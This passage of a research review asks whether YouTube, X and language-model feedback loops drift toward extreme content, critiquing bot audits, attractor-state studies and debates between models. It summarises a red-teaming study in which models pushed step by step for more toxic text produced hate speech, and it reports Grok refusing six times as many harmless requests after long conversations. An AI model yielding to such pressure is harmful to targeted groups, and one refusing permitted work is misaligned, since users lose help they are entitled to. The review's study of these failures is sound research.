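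Dartmouth's news article *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* (2023) reports that such events occurred only "a handful of times". That fairly describes 0.01% of visits, but the events involved 3% of participants in about five months, which is harder to dismiss on a platform of YouTube's size. For extremist channels alone, 1% of participants were involved. The researchers call their results a lower bound and warn that even very low rates could expose many vulnerable people.

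The definition also captures only part of what people mean by a rabbit hole. It requires only one jump to a more extreme type of channel. If the viewer subscribes after that jump and then goes deeper, the later steps don't count. The researchers separately checked whether longer sessions contained more alternative or extremist material, and found no such trend.

The strongest evidence for preference comes from a survey that many of the participants had answered in 2018. Those who scored higher on hostile sexism spent far more time on these channels two years later. The model predicts 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week at the bottom of the sexism scale and 383 minutes at the top, although the range around the second figure runs from 76 to 1,933. Nyhan told Dartmouth that the team took this to mean that "people are seeking this content out".

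That is plausible, but the 2018 survey came too late to settle the matter. As the paper acknowledges, YouTube may have helped form some of these attitudes before then. People whom the older algorithm had led to extremist channels might also have subscribed by 2020, and the study would then count them as seeking the material out.

### Sixty videos together, sixty apart

In their later bot study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to supply the comparison that viewing records lack. They took a newer Nielsen panel, covering October 2021 to December 2022, and cut the records of heavy users into stretches of 120 consecutive videos. They classified each stretch by its first 60 videos only so that later viewing could not influence the selection.

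The researchers chose 125 of these histories, of which 32 were centrist and 93 contained low, medium or high amounts of far-right viewing. Far-right histories made up only about 1% of the full collection, so the researchers included far more of them than a random sample would.

For each history, four bots with real Google accounts watched the same first 60 videos. At that point YouTube had the same information about all four. Then they separated:

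- The control bot kept replaying the real person's history for another 60 videos.
- The "up next" bot always took the first recommendation in the sidebar.
- Another bot picked at random from the top 30 sidebar recommendations.
- The last picked at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

The researchers repeated this two or three times for most histories to allow for the noise floor. In total they collected 1,304 paths of 120 videos. They then subtracted:

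preference = partisanship of the user's path − partisanship of the algorithm's path

Suppose the real person's last 60 videos average +0.20, and the up-next bot's average +0.12. The preference is +0.08, so the person watched more right-wing material than YouTube's top suggestions would have supplied. A negative result would mean that the recommendations were more right-wing than the videos the person chose.

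The differences were small for centrist histories. For far-right histories, all three algorithmic bots tended to watch less partisan videos than the control did, and the gap widened with the amount of far-right viewing. The researchers got similar results for far-left histories. They also got similar results when they subscribed the bots of the 17 heaviest far-right viewers to the channels those people visited most.

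They also modelled the gap at each step t:

preference at step t = α + β₁t + terms for the centre, right and far-right videos in the first 60

The baseline gap α was 0.029 for the up-next bot, 0.016 for the random sidebar bot and 0.047 for the homepage bot. One standard deviation on this partisanship scale is 0.08, so the gaps are modest but real. Each additional far-right video in the shared history increased the gap by 0.002 to 0.003.

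The design also addressed a question left over from the panel study, in which people who watched several far-right videos in one session tended to watch more of them afterwards. Either the recommender had reacted to the burst or the person's interests had changed. After such bursts, real users watched more partisan videos than bots that had the same history and then followed recommendations, which suggests that the users' interests had changed.

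### How close to zero is zero?

The depth coefficient, β₁, is the important result for drift. The paper reports it as 0.000 for all three bots and concludes that paths do not become more or less extreme over time. This is the best available evidence against a steady drift toward extreme videos on YouTube, but the paper's conclusion is slightly stronger than the coefficient supports.

A coefficient rounded to 0.000 could be anything up to 0.0005 per step. Over 60 steps that adds up to 0.03, as large as the main effect for the up-next bot. An earlier version of the paper marks the up-next depth coefficient as statistically significant, though the text describes it as no different from zero. The published table does not mark it as significant. Neither version gives enough digits to tell which way any trend went.

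β₁ describes the gap between two paths, which can stay constant while both paths move. To rule out such shared movement, the researchers would need to report each bot's trend separately. For a reader interested in drift, those trends would be more useful than the difference between them.

### What the subtraction leaves in

"Preference" is too strong a word for what remains after the subtraction. The control bot replays the history of someone who was using YouTube normally and had presumably clicked on many recommendations. The design therefore compares a person choosing with the recommender's help to the recommender choosing alone, and doesn't include a person who had no recommendations. If years of suggestions had shaped someone's taste for far-right videos, the formula would attribute that taste entirely to the person.

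The recommender could also have an effect by making extreme videos available, even if most of its suggestions are mild. If a sidebar had 28 moderate videos and two extreme ones, the random bot would nearly always pick a moderate video, and the result would count as moderation. But a person who wanted the extreme videos would find them there. The 2020 browsing data suggest that this happens, since viewers of extremist videos followed the more extreme recommendations disproportionately often.

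Averages can also hide opposite effects on different viewers. Suppose that 10% of viewers watch videos averaging +0.30 on their own and +0.10 when they follow the recommender, while the other 90% watch videos averaging 0 on their own and +0.02 with the recommender. The overall average falls from 0.030 to 0.028, so the recommender moderates viewing on average even though it makes viewing more partisan for 90% of viewers.

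Nothing in the bot study suggests that this is happening to many centrists, but with 32 centrist histories, the study could easily miss something that happens to 3% of people. The main experiment also included no one from the moderately conservative groups, who seem the most likely to move further right.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues name several other limits. The results apply only to YouTube since its 2019 changes. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The researchers scored whole channels rather than individual videos. About 20% of videos had no score, although filling in estimates for them did not change the findings.

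### Forgetting

The same researchers measured how long a far-right viewing history continues to affect YouTube's recommendations. A bot watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist's history. They call the number of videos it takes after the switch for the recommendations to match a centrist's the "forgetting time".

The sidebar's average recommendation became moderate after about 30 videos, whether the history began with 30 or 120 far-right videos. The homepage changed more slowly. Its average also became moderate after roughly 30 videos, but a few far-right recommendations still appeared after 90, and a longer far-right history delayed the change.

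This fits Chandio and colleagues' finding that the most recent video has an especially large effect. It is also reassuring, because it means that people can change their YouTube recommendations by watching different videos. The experiment measures how quickly YouTube responds to a change in viewing habits, but it doesn't measure how easily people make that change. The bot had to watch 30 moderate videos in a row while the sidebar still showed far-right ones. A real person trying to lose interest in far-right videos might click on one of those, and could take weeks to watch 30 moderate ones.

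### Algorithm or preference?

*Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* gives the opposite impression from the bot study. Six of the seven studies it covers on extremist content implicated the recommender. One of them found that viewers could get from counter-extremism videos to extremist ones within two clicks. This shows that a route exists, but not how many people take it or what they would have watched otherwise.

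A similar problem affects *Normalizing toxicity*, in which researchers set up accounts for four invented types of young user. The share of misogynistic content on the accounts' "For You" pages rose from 13% to 56% in five days. This rise is much steeper than any in the YouTube audits, but its conflict with the bot study is not enough reason to call it an artefact.

The feeds changed between the first day and the fifth. There were no matching accounts that behaved differently, so the measured change combines the feed's response with the habits the researchers gave each type. For two of the four types, softer content later began to replace the overtly misogynistic material.

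Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Haroon and colleagues compared later recommendations with earlier ones and found a slight increase in partisanship. The bot study compared recommendations with what a real person watched and found that the person's choices were more partisan. These findings are compatible, because a sidebar can favour a viewer's side and still be less partisan than what the viewer watches. For YouTube since 2019, the evidence favours preference as the main reason people watch a lot of extreme material. There is much weaker evidence about how the recommender affects the small number of people who had not been looking for such material.

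### Two comparisons on X

Morosini and colleagues replaced scripted bots with a language model. Over 24 days in November 2024, they ran 1,120 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, and OpenAI's GPT-4o decided how each account reacted to each post. It could like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts had 14 personas, which combined census demographics with political types from the Pew Research Center. Because 80 accounts shared each persona, the researchers could keep the behaviour policy π fixed and change one thing that X could see. They call the effect of such a change the policy-conditional signal response:

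Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Here S is what the platform can observe about the account, and Y summarises what the platform shows it, such as the share of toxic posts. For example, two accounts might act on the same progressive persona, while one profile gives an age of 25 and the other 55. If X shows them different amounts of toxic content on average, the profile caused the difference. Ordinary audits cannot isolate the profile's effect, because their older and younger users also behave differently.

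The study's best-known results come from a different comparison, between X's algorithmic "For You" feed and its "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Each account alternated between the two feeds.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Change in For You | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +80% | −4%* |
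| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32% | +37% | +26% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6%* | −1%* | −17% |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The percentages are relative, so the 39% increase takes toxic posts from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%.

This comparison estimates what happens when a user switches feeds. It doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm, because For You also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. GPT-4o chose whom to follow from a list that X suggested, which influenced both feeds, so the Following feed isn't a neutral baseline.

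The demographic comparison instead tests whether X treats the same behaviour differently depending on the user's apparent age, gender or location. Averaged over all personas, only two of 18 effects were significant, and neither survived a correction for the number of tests. But the averages hid effects in opposite directions. Joint tests of all the personas found effects on every type of content, and 26 of the 252 individual effects were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance.

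A feed can therefore amplify toxic posts equally for users of all ages, so an auditor who found no demographic effect could not conclude that the feed was harmless. A feed can also react to age without amplifying anything overall. The two comparisons also depend on GPT-4o to different degrees. If it likes angry posts more than a person would, and by the same amount for every profile, that bias cancels out of the demographic comparison but could still inflate the difference between the feeds.

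Neither comparison measures drift. Both average over days of browsing, so they can't show whether a feed was more toxic from the start or became more toxic as the accounts used it.

### What X's code adds

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) instead read the recommender code that X published in 2025, about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision backwards until the trace ended either in the published code or at something X had withheld. They found 13 points where withheld material stopped the trace.

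Bekavac and Mayer did find things in X's released code that no set of accounts could have revealed. The code allows X's language model, Grok, to label posts as politically left, right or neutral, and can log how many of each kind a given user receives. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and they found nothing in the release that contradicts this. They also found that if an author had a paid blue checkmark, the 2023 code multiplied the scores of that author's posts by four for followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 version no longer applies those multipliers, but it still passes the checkmark to the ranking model.

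The code does not show how much the checkmark now counts, because the ranking model is missing. All 30 weights that combine the model's predictions are placeholder zeros, and X sets the real ones elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer can therefore identify the mechanisms in the release, but not which are active or how they affect anyone's feed.

X's public code can't explain why right-leaning posts did better in For You, because the dates don't match. The accounts ran in November 2024, but X updated the code in July 2023 and then not substantially until September 2025. The code is more useful as a source of hypotheses. For example, an auditor who knows that the checkmark enters the ranking can set up accounts to test its effect.

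### From exposure to belief

All of these studies measure what people see or watch, but much of the public worry is about what they come to believe. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 people to test directly whether exposure changes beliefs.

For three of the experiments, the researchers built a site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After an opening video, participants chose the next one from four recommendations, up to four times. For a random half of participants, three of the four recommendations shared the slant of the video they had just watched. The other participants got two from each side. The researchers surveyed everyone about a week before and again straight after.

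When shown slanted lists instead of balanced ones, conservatives chose a share of liberal videos that was 12 percentage points lower, and liberals chose a share that was 6 points higher. Random clicking would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so most of the change reflects what was on the lists. With either type of list, people also chose videos from their own side slightly more often than chance would predict.

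Their opinions hardly moved. The experiments could reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most comparisons showed no detectable shift. In the third experiment, however, slanted recommendations made conservatives slightly more conservative on the minimum wage, by 0.03, and shifted moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. Both shifts were in the same direction and came from the largest experiment, so it would be hasty to dismiss them as noise, but they did not appear in a second experiment on the same issue.

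The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole effect directly. Participants watched a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalation made no detectable difference to their opinions. Moderates' opinions depended more on whether the videos were liberal or conservative.

Liu and colleagues had to construct that sequence artificially. When they analysed the transcripts of videos that YouTube actually recommended, the videos recommended after extreme ones were slightly milder.

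The average session lasted 23 minutes, and the recommendations were not personalized. Months of personalized recommendations might have an effect that one session did not, and a small group of susceptible people could have reacted without affecting the averages. Larger experiments may not resolve this soon, since Liu and colleagues already had trouble finding enough participants for studies this long.

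## Laboratory chains in which models read their own output

Every study of YouTube or X depends on people, even if only through their recorded viewing histories. With a language model, researchers can leave people out. They supply a first text and repeatedly feed the model's output back in as input, so nobody's taste for dramatic material can explain the result. The researchers still choose the first text and the instruction, and both strongly affect the result.

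### The telephone game

In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the transmission chain, an experiment like the children's game of telephone. One person reads a story and retells it to a second, who retells it to a third, and the researcher compares the versions. Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran such chains with language models in 2023 and found biases similar to people's, such as a bias toward information about threats. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) then introduced a way to measure where the chains end up.

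At each step, a model received a task and the text from the previous step, but no earlier text, as under the replace rule described above.

Perez and colleagues started from 20 human-written texts. In each chain, one model repeated one task for 50 steps. The task was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. They tested six models and ran each combination of text, task and model five times, for a total of 1,800 chains. Software scored every output for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

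Toxicity, measured as a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, fell. Scores quickly clustered tightly near zero, although the researchers had chosen starting texts to cover a range of toxicity. This is evidence against the idea that chains naturally become nastier. It is weaker evidence about extremity, because a polite essay about a secret plan to starve the public could also score close to zero.

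The other properties depended more on the task and the model. Rephrasing largely preserved the texts' positivity, while the two freer tasks changed it. Texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o mini.

When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. A developer who compared the models on single answers would have picked the more toxic one for a long chain.

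### Estimating an attractor

An attractor is a region of outputs that chains from different starting points tend to reach and stay in. Perez and colleagues estimate its location for each property by fitting a straight line through their chains:

score after 50 steps = I + s × score of the starting text

The slope s shows how much the starting text still matters at the end. If the same line also describes the next 50 steps, and the 50 after that, the scores converge whenever s lies between −1 and 1. They define:

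position = I ÷ (1 − s)

strength = 1 − s

Suppose that I is 0.02 and s is 0.1. A text with a toxicity of 0.80 falls to 0.10 after 50 steps, 0.03 after 100 and 0.023 after 150. The attractor's position is 0.022 and its strength is 0.9.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, and the attractors for toxicity were the strongest. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. An additional experiment that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed showed the same pattern. A chatbot that proposes its own next question has a lot of freedom, so its tendencies could affect its output more than they would in a chain of paraphrases.

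The method is simple and useful, but "strength" is a misleading name for what it measures, which is how little a chain's later outputs depend on its starting text. A program that ignored its input and always returned an unrelated random text would have a slope of about zero, and so a strength of about 1, although its outputs would never settle.

The line also starts at the human-written text, so it combines the effect of the first rewriting with the effects of later ones. A model that deleted all insults at step 1 and didn't drift afterwards would still get a high strength for toxicity. Perez and colleagues address this separately by comparing the spread of scores at each later step with the spread at step 1. In most cases the difference grew as the chain went on, especially with the freer tasks.

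A more serious problem for a political audit is that a single attractor position can fall where few chains end up. With the two Llama models, positivity split into two peaks. If half of an auditor's chains ended far left and half far right regardless of where they started, the straight line would put the attractor in the centre.

### Lost facts and short loops

Models eventually lose some of a text's meaning even when instructed to preserve it. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. They took 150 documents from each of three collections and mainly used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check how many of the original facts survived.

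Facts disappeared most slowly when the other language was French, German or Dutch, and fastest when it was Thai. On news articles, chains through Thai lost facts four to six times as fast as those through French.

In one of these chains, the original article reports that a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. By the tenth round trip, a bus is fined because a large rock came loose from it. By the fiftieth, a rock has hit the bus, the bus has been compensated and there has been an explosion on the road. The story became more dramatic even though nobody asked for that. This is one example chosen for illustration, and the study measured the loss of facts rather than sensationalism, so its results can't show whether invented details tend to be more alarming than the ones they replace.

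Mohamed and colleagues reduced the distortion, but could not eliminate it, by using a more restrictive prompt and controlling the temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each word.

Randomness has an even larger effect on chains that only rephrase. Geng and colleagues took the opening sentences of books, film scripts and news articles and had models rephrase each one 50 times in a row. With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the likeliest next word, the chains usually ended up repeating short loops. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, the same models produced many more distinct sentences.

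An auditor who turns randomness off makes a chain easier to reproduce, but may also lock it into a loop that users of the ordinary product would never see. Changing the model partway does not fully prevent repetition, since some sentences still came back when Geng and colleagues alternated between GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

They also point out a mathematical limit on such chains. Suppose that X and Y are two collections of starting sentences, and P is one step of the chain. Then:

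D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y)

D measures how easily someone could tell which collection a sentence came from, so processing both collections in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. A chain that keeps only its last output can therefore lose information about its start but never regain it. This doesn't limit where the chain goes, so mild and angry starting texts could converge on a mild text, an angry text or a text on an unrelated subject.

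### Does the prompt decide?

Tacheny ran two 50-step loops on the same model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Both began with the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In one loop, Tacheny prompted the model for a slightly more natural version with exactly the same meaning. In the other, Tacheny prompted it for a one-sentence summary and then a complete negation of its main idea.

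Tacheny measured how similar each output was to the previous one, with 1 meaning identical. In the rewriting loop, similarity stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, and the sentence moved around for about 20 steps before settling into one region of meaning. In the negation loop, similarity was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and no stable region formed. Tacheny calls the first regime contractive and the second exploratory. A third regime, in which a chain cycles between a few regions, did not occur.

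The demonstration is clear, but it used only one small model and one starting sentence. The second prompt also required a reversal at every step, so a change in meaning was to be expected. Geng and colleagues found that two different wordings of a rephrasing instruction affected GPT-4o mini's chains less than the decoding setting did. Together, the two results suggest that the task in the prompt matters a lot, while its exact wording may matter less than the amount of randomness. Neither study scored its outputs for extremity.

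### Models in debate

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial social and policy questions for 20 turns. They instructed one model to support a statement and the other to oppose it, and gave each model three reasons for its side from the website ProCon.org.

The debaters were copies of the same model in "self-play" and different models in "mixed play". Self-play shows how a model's output changes when it responds only to copies of itself, so it is the baseline for measuring the influence of a different model.

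Ko and Geiping turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic. Without that step, a reply about one policy would be far from a reply about another even if both had the same style. Each model's conversations began in a region it shared with the others and then moved toward a region of its own. The researchers call these regions attractor-like basins and measure how separate they are:

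separation of A = average squared distance from A's final replies to the nearest other model's ÷ average squared distance of A's final replies from their own centre

The scores ran from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take a score above one to mean that a model's basin is separate from its nearest neighbour's, but the formula can't give a score below one. Its numerator is the model's own spread, plus the other model's spread, plus the squared distance between their centres, and its denominator is the model's own spread. Two completely overlapping models with equal spreads would therefore score 2, and Nemotron's 1.50 is compatible with complete overlap with a model whose replies are less spread out. Only Gemini Flash scored well above 2.

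The basins may still be real, although their boundaries are less certain than the scores suggest, because other evidence for them doesn't depend on this score. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the self-play debates three times, the conversations returned to similar regions. Models also separated when the researchers dropped the debating roles and asked both copies to discuss the topic.

### Unequal influence

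When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the final replies from their separate self-play debates. Ko and Geiping drew a line from one model's self-play endpoint to the other's and measured how far each model moved along it. This pull is 0 if a model doesn't move toward its partner and 1 if it moves all the way to the partner's self-play endpoint.

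| Pair | Closer together by | Pulled further toward its partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68.0% | GPT-4.1 nano |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash | 52.7% | Gemini Flash |
| Qwen 3.5 and Claude Haiku | 26.9% | Qwen 3.5, by very little |
| Nemotron and Claude Haiku | 4.0% | Nemotron |
| Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash | −1.3% | Grok 4.1 |

In the last two rows, one model moved toward its partner's position, but the two hardly got closer because models also moved sideways, away from the line between them. This sideways movement was larger than the average pull for every model with reported figures, so a mixed debate is not simply a compromise between two self-play debates.

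Claude Haiku was the hardest to influence, with an average pull of 0.266, and other models commented more on the conversation itself when talking to Claude Haiku. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest pull, 0.665, but it appears in only one of the 17 listed pairings, with another OpenAI model, which is too little evidence to conclude that it is generally easy to influence.

Both measures probably overstate the effect of a partner. The final replies of a mixed pair come from one conversation, whereas the self-play replies come from two, so some of the 23.6% may arise because both debaters are answering the same points. Random variation also creates a positive pull where no influence exists. If a model's self-play debate ends unusually far from the partner's, a second run will tend to end closer to the partner's, whoever the model is talking to. The differences between models are therefore more informative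 than the positive average pull.

The part of the study most relevant to drift toward extremity is a short questionnaire in which each model rated its support for the proposition from 1 to 5 after every turn. When two copies of a model discussed a topic without assigned sides, their ratings settled at a level that depended on the model. Grok 4.1 stayed on the supportive side and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint, but neither moved steadily toward an extreme.

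Debates between different models varied more. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften whichever side they argued. Some GPT models instructed to oppose a proposition became more supportive of it, while Grok remained strongly supportive.

This is direct evidence against the simplest fear, that a model talking to itself about politics will inevitably become more radical. But each model's reported level averages 20 topics, so a model that became strongly supportive on ten and strongly opposed on ten would still score near the middle. The models also rated themselves, so a model could keep choosing 3 on the questionnaire while its arguments became more extreme. Only scoring the replies would reveal that change.

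### Spiritual bliss

In the most famous laboratory chain, two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other with no task, and their conversations drifted far in an unexpected direction. Anthropic, which makes Claude, described the test in May 2025 in the model's system card, a report on its tests of a new model. It analysed 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote spiritual or poetic text. By the end, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or stretches of silence. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained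 the model to do this.

Later accounts sometimes exaggerate how consistent the ending was. Ko and Geiping apply the 90% figure to the entire progression into symbolic communication, but Anthropic used it for the early turn to philosophy and gave no exact figure for the final stage.

The pattern also appeared when Claude had been given a task. In about 13% of automated safety tests, including some that gave Claude a harmful role, the conversation reached the same state within 50 turns. One of these conversations became milder by any sensible extremity score. Claude began by describing a hidden criminal network to an auditor who was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and ended with lines resembling Zen poetry.

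The experimenters chose the length of the chain, and their choice changed the outcome. The copies stopped after about seven turns when Anthropic let them end the conversation. They still discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but usually finished before the emojis and silence. An auditor who makes a chatbot continue for 30 turns may likewise record an ending that few real conversations would reach.

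Ko and Geiping cite an explanation from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which each copy responds with slightly more warmth than the other showed, and these small increases compound. The explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, a model with a slight tendency toward suspicion or outrage could amplify that instead.

There is at least one hint of a less benign case. A 2026 forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes 30-turn conversations between copies of several models, with opening prompts such as "talk about anything". GPT-5.2 drifted into engineering and kept revising a document it had invented. A reader's comment quotes the project's analysis of Grok 4.1 Fast, which reports "escalating pornographic content", particularly in two conversations. This escalation is not political, but it shows a closed loop can intensify material many users would not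 want.

### Newer models in the same loop

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested whether the bliss pattern occurs in models other than Claude and whether reaching it changes what a model says afterwards. They ran five 60-message conversations with each of seven models, all beginning with "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the stage each conversation had reached.

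Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the spiritual stages within the first half and stayed there, as did three models from companies other than Anthropic: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The study did not run conversations with the two strongest models in its sample, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so it can't show whether they behave the same way.

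The researchers next gave six of the models questionnaires with a finished conversation still in the context. The models' answers described the world as better and safer than their answers without one. They were also more likely to support the ideas that morality and truth are relative, that nature is conscious and that events are determined in advance, and less likely to support mechanistic explanations.

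These are large changes of outlook, and some people would consider them philosophically extreme, but they are not shifts along a left–right scale or toward conspiracy theories. Part of the change comes from the instructions, which encouraged open-ended discussion and could shift answers even without a conversation. Lopez-Sola and colleagues checked this and found that the full conversation changed more positions than the instructions alone.

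Conversation also made most of the models that had room for improvement more likely to respond safely to harmful scientific requests, though GPT-4.1 nano hardly changed. The improvement was larger after conversations that reached spiritual bliss, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of bliss because most of those conversations came from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, while most of the others came from Grok and GPT-4.1 nano. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer, so much of the effect may come from having a long, calm conversation in the context, with little from the spiritual content.

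Grok's gain came with more refusals of harmless requests, about six times as many after conversation as before. A chain can thus appear safer on one measure while becoming less useful on another.

The starting material also influences these maps of attractors. Bricknell's *Mapping LLM attractor states* (2026) found a "sensual / embodied" cluster in DeepSeek V3, but about 20% of the input conversations were already close to pornographic. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such cluster with the same kind of input, so both the model and the input seem to matter. Conversations that all begin with "Hello!" can't show where a model would go from a question about immigration or food prices.

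This is why the absence of political extremity in the free conversations is only weak reassurance. The researchers were not looking for it, and only Ko and Geiping's debates were about political questions. The experiments show that models can move far from a neutral start with no human steering and that where they end up depends heavily on the model, but not that every outcome is politically harmless.

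### When the loop runs through training

The chains so far leave the model unchanged. Developers can also train a new version of a model on text that an earlier version wrote. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tests whether this strengthens traits such as misanthropy or sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

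Traits mostly persisted or faded. They grew reliably in one setting, where the researchers kept training the same model from one cycle to the next using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The growth disappeared when each cycle started from the original model. An earlier study had found that political bias grew over repeated training cycles in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

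These results concern a different process, and a trait that stays stable under repeated training does not guarantee stable answers within a conversation. They do weaken the intuition that feeding a system its own output must amplify its initial bias, since this happens only sometimes and depends on the details of the loop.

### Asking for worse

*Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a model's output moved rapidly toward hateful content. The researchers started with a simple positive or negative statement about an ethnic, national or religious group and asked the model to make it more toxic. They then repeatedly gave the model its latest output and asked for something worse. A run ended when the model's safety system rated the exchange highly unsafe or when the text repeated an earlier version.

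The main tests used PaLM 2, an older Google model, with its adjustable filters at their weakest setting. The researchers completed 75,960 runs, covering 1,266 groups, two starting statements and 30 combinations of settings. PaLM 2 complied at least once in 93% of runs, and the average run lasted 5.1 steps. The system blocked the first request in about 24% of the runs about religions but only about 5% of those about ethnic groups.

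Despite its name, the "rabbit hole" test differs from a YouTube audit in its behaviour policy. A YouTube puppet accepts whatever comes next, whereas this auditor demanded more toxic output at every step. The depth of a run therefore measures how long the model's safeguards withstand that pressure. It can't show whether the model would have become more toxic without it.

In the telephone-game experiment, Perez and colleagues also fed models only their latest output, and they too tested a version of Mistral 7B. Their tasks were neutral, and toxicity fell toward zero, whereas Mistral produced severe hate speech in the study that requested greater toxicity. The difference in instructions is the obvious reason toxicity moved in opposite directions, although the comparison is rough because the studies used different starting texts and measures.

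Some of the content came from the models. The auditors allowed them to add new targets but named none, and the models repeatedly added groups such as women and immigrants. The auditors asked for more hatred, but the models' training influenced which groups it was about. A political audit could similarly find that a user pushes for stronger claims while the model determines which conspiracy theory appears.

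Several smaller open models complied, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted the procedure. Google strengthened its safeguards after hearing about the results. The experiment is best read as a record of how particular models handled deliberate pressure at the time. To learn whether the safeguards failed because the escalation was gradual, an auditor would need a comparison arm that asked for the worst version immediately.

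### A model that sets its own next task

None of these loops reproduces self-suggestion as chatbots use it. Three literature searches found no experiment that feeds a model's own suggested follow-ups back to it. The gap is surprising because such an experiment would need little more than a script that always accepts the first suggestion.

The nearest equivalent is *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025). Szeider told AI agents that they had no task and could do what they wanted. At the end of each cycle, an agent wrote a note to itself, which became part of its next input. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who gave minimal replies. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run.

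In seven runs, the agent invented a project and worked on it. In four, it designed experiments on its own thinking, such as predicting what it would do in the next cycle. In the remaining seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

All the runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 became projects, and all those with Claude Opus 4.1 became philosophical. Grok 4 produced one run of each type. The consistency of GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 suggests stable preferences, but three runs per model is a small sample. Szeider also ran most models with little or no randomness, so repeated runs might have varied more at ordinary settings.

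In one run, an o3 agent choosing its own steps started by studying ant colonies and moved on to algorithms that imitate how ants find paths. It then proposed an algorithm with "negative pheromones" that mark routes to avoid, wrote code to simulate it and looked for bugs. The topic changed substantially, but each step followed sensibly from the one before, and nothing resembled radicalization.

Szeider's agents wrote notes to plan their own work, whereas the ByteDance system described earlier generates suggestions to maximise users' clicks. If people click more often on alarming questions, that objective could favour alarming suggestions even in a model whose notes to itself stay calm. A closed loop with a general-purpose model would miss this effect, so a useful experiment would have to test the suggestion system that users see.

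## Scripted conversations with deployed chatbots

Testing deployed chatbots means putting a user back into the loop, so researchers have to decide what that user types. The closest counterpart to a sock-puppet audit of radicalization is *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism. It reports on 180 conversations in which ISD analysts posed as users drawn to antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants.

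### Ten systems, ten turns each

Six of the ten systems are general-purpose chatbots. Three are companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. The last is Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a social network that has drawn scrutiny for its far-right users. Dukić and colleagues mostly analyse Arya separately and call the other nine systems "mainstream".

The analysts played three kinds of user, one for each phase. In the "priming" phase, the user is curious or aggrieved but not yet an extremist. In "reinforcement", the user already holds extremist beliefs, and in "behavioural escalation" the user wants to act on them. Each phase had its own conversations, so differences between phases reflect the change of user rather than drift. With two analysts, three domains and three phases, each system had 18 conversations of ten turns, for a total of 1,800 replies across all systems.

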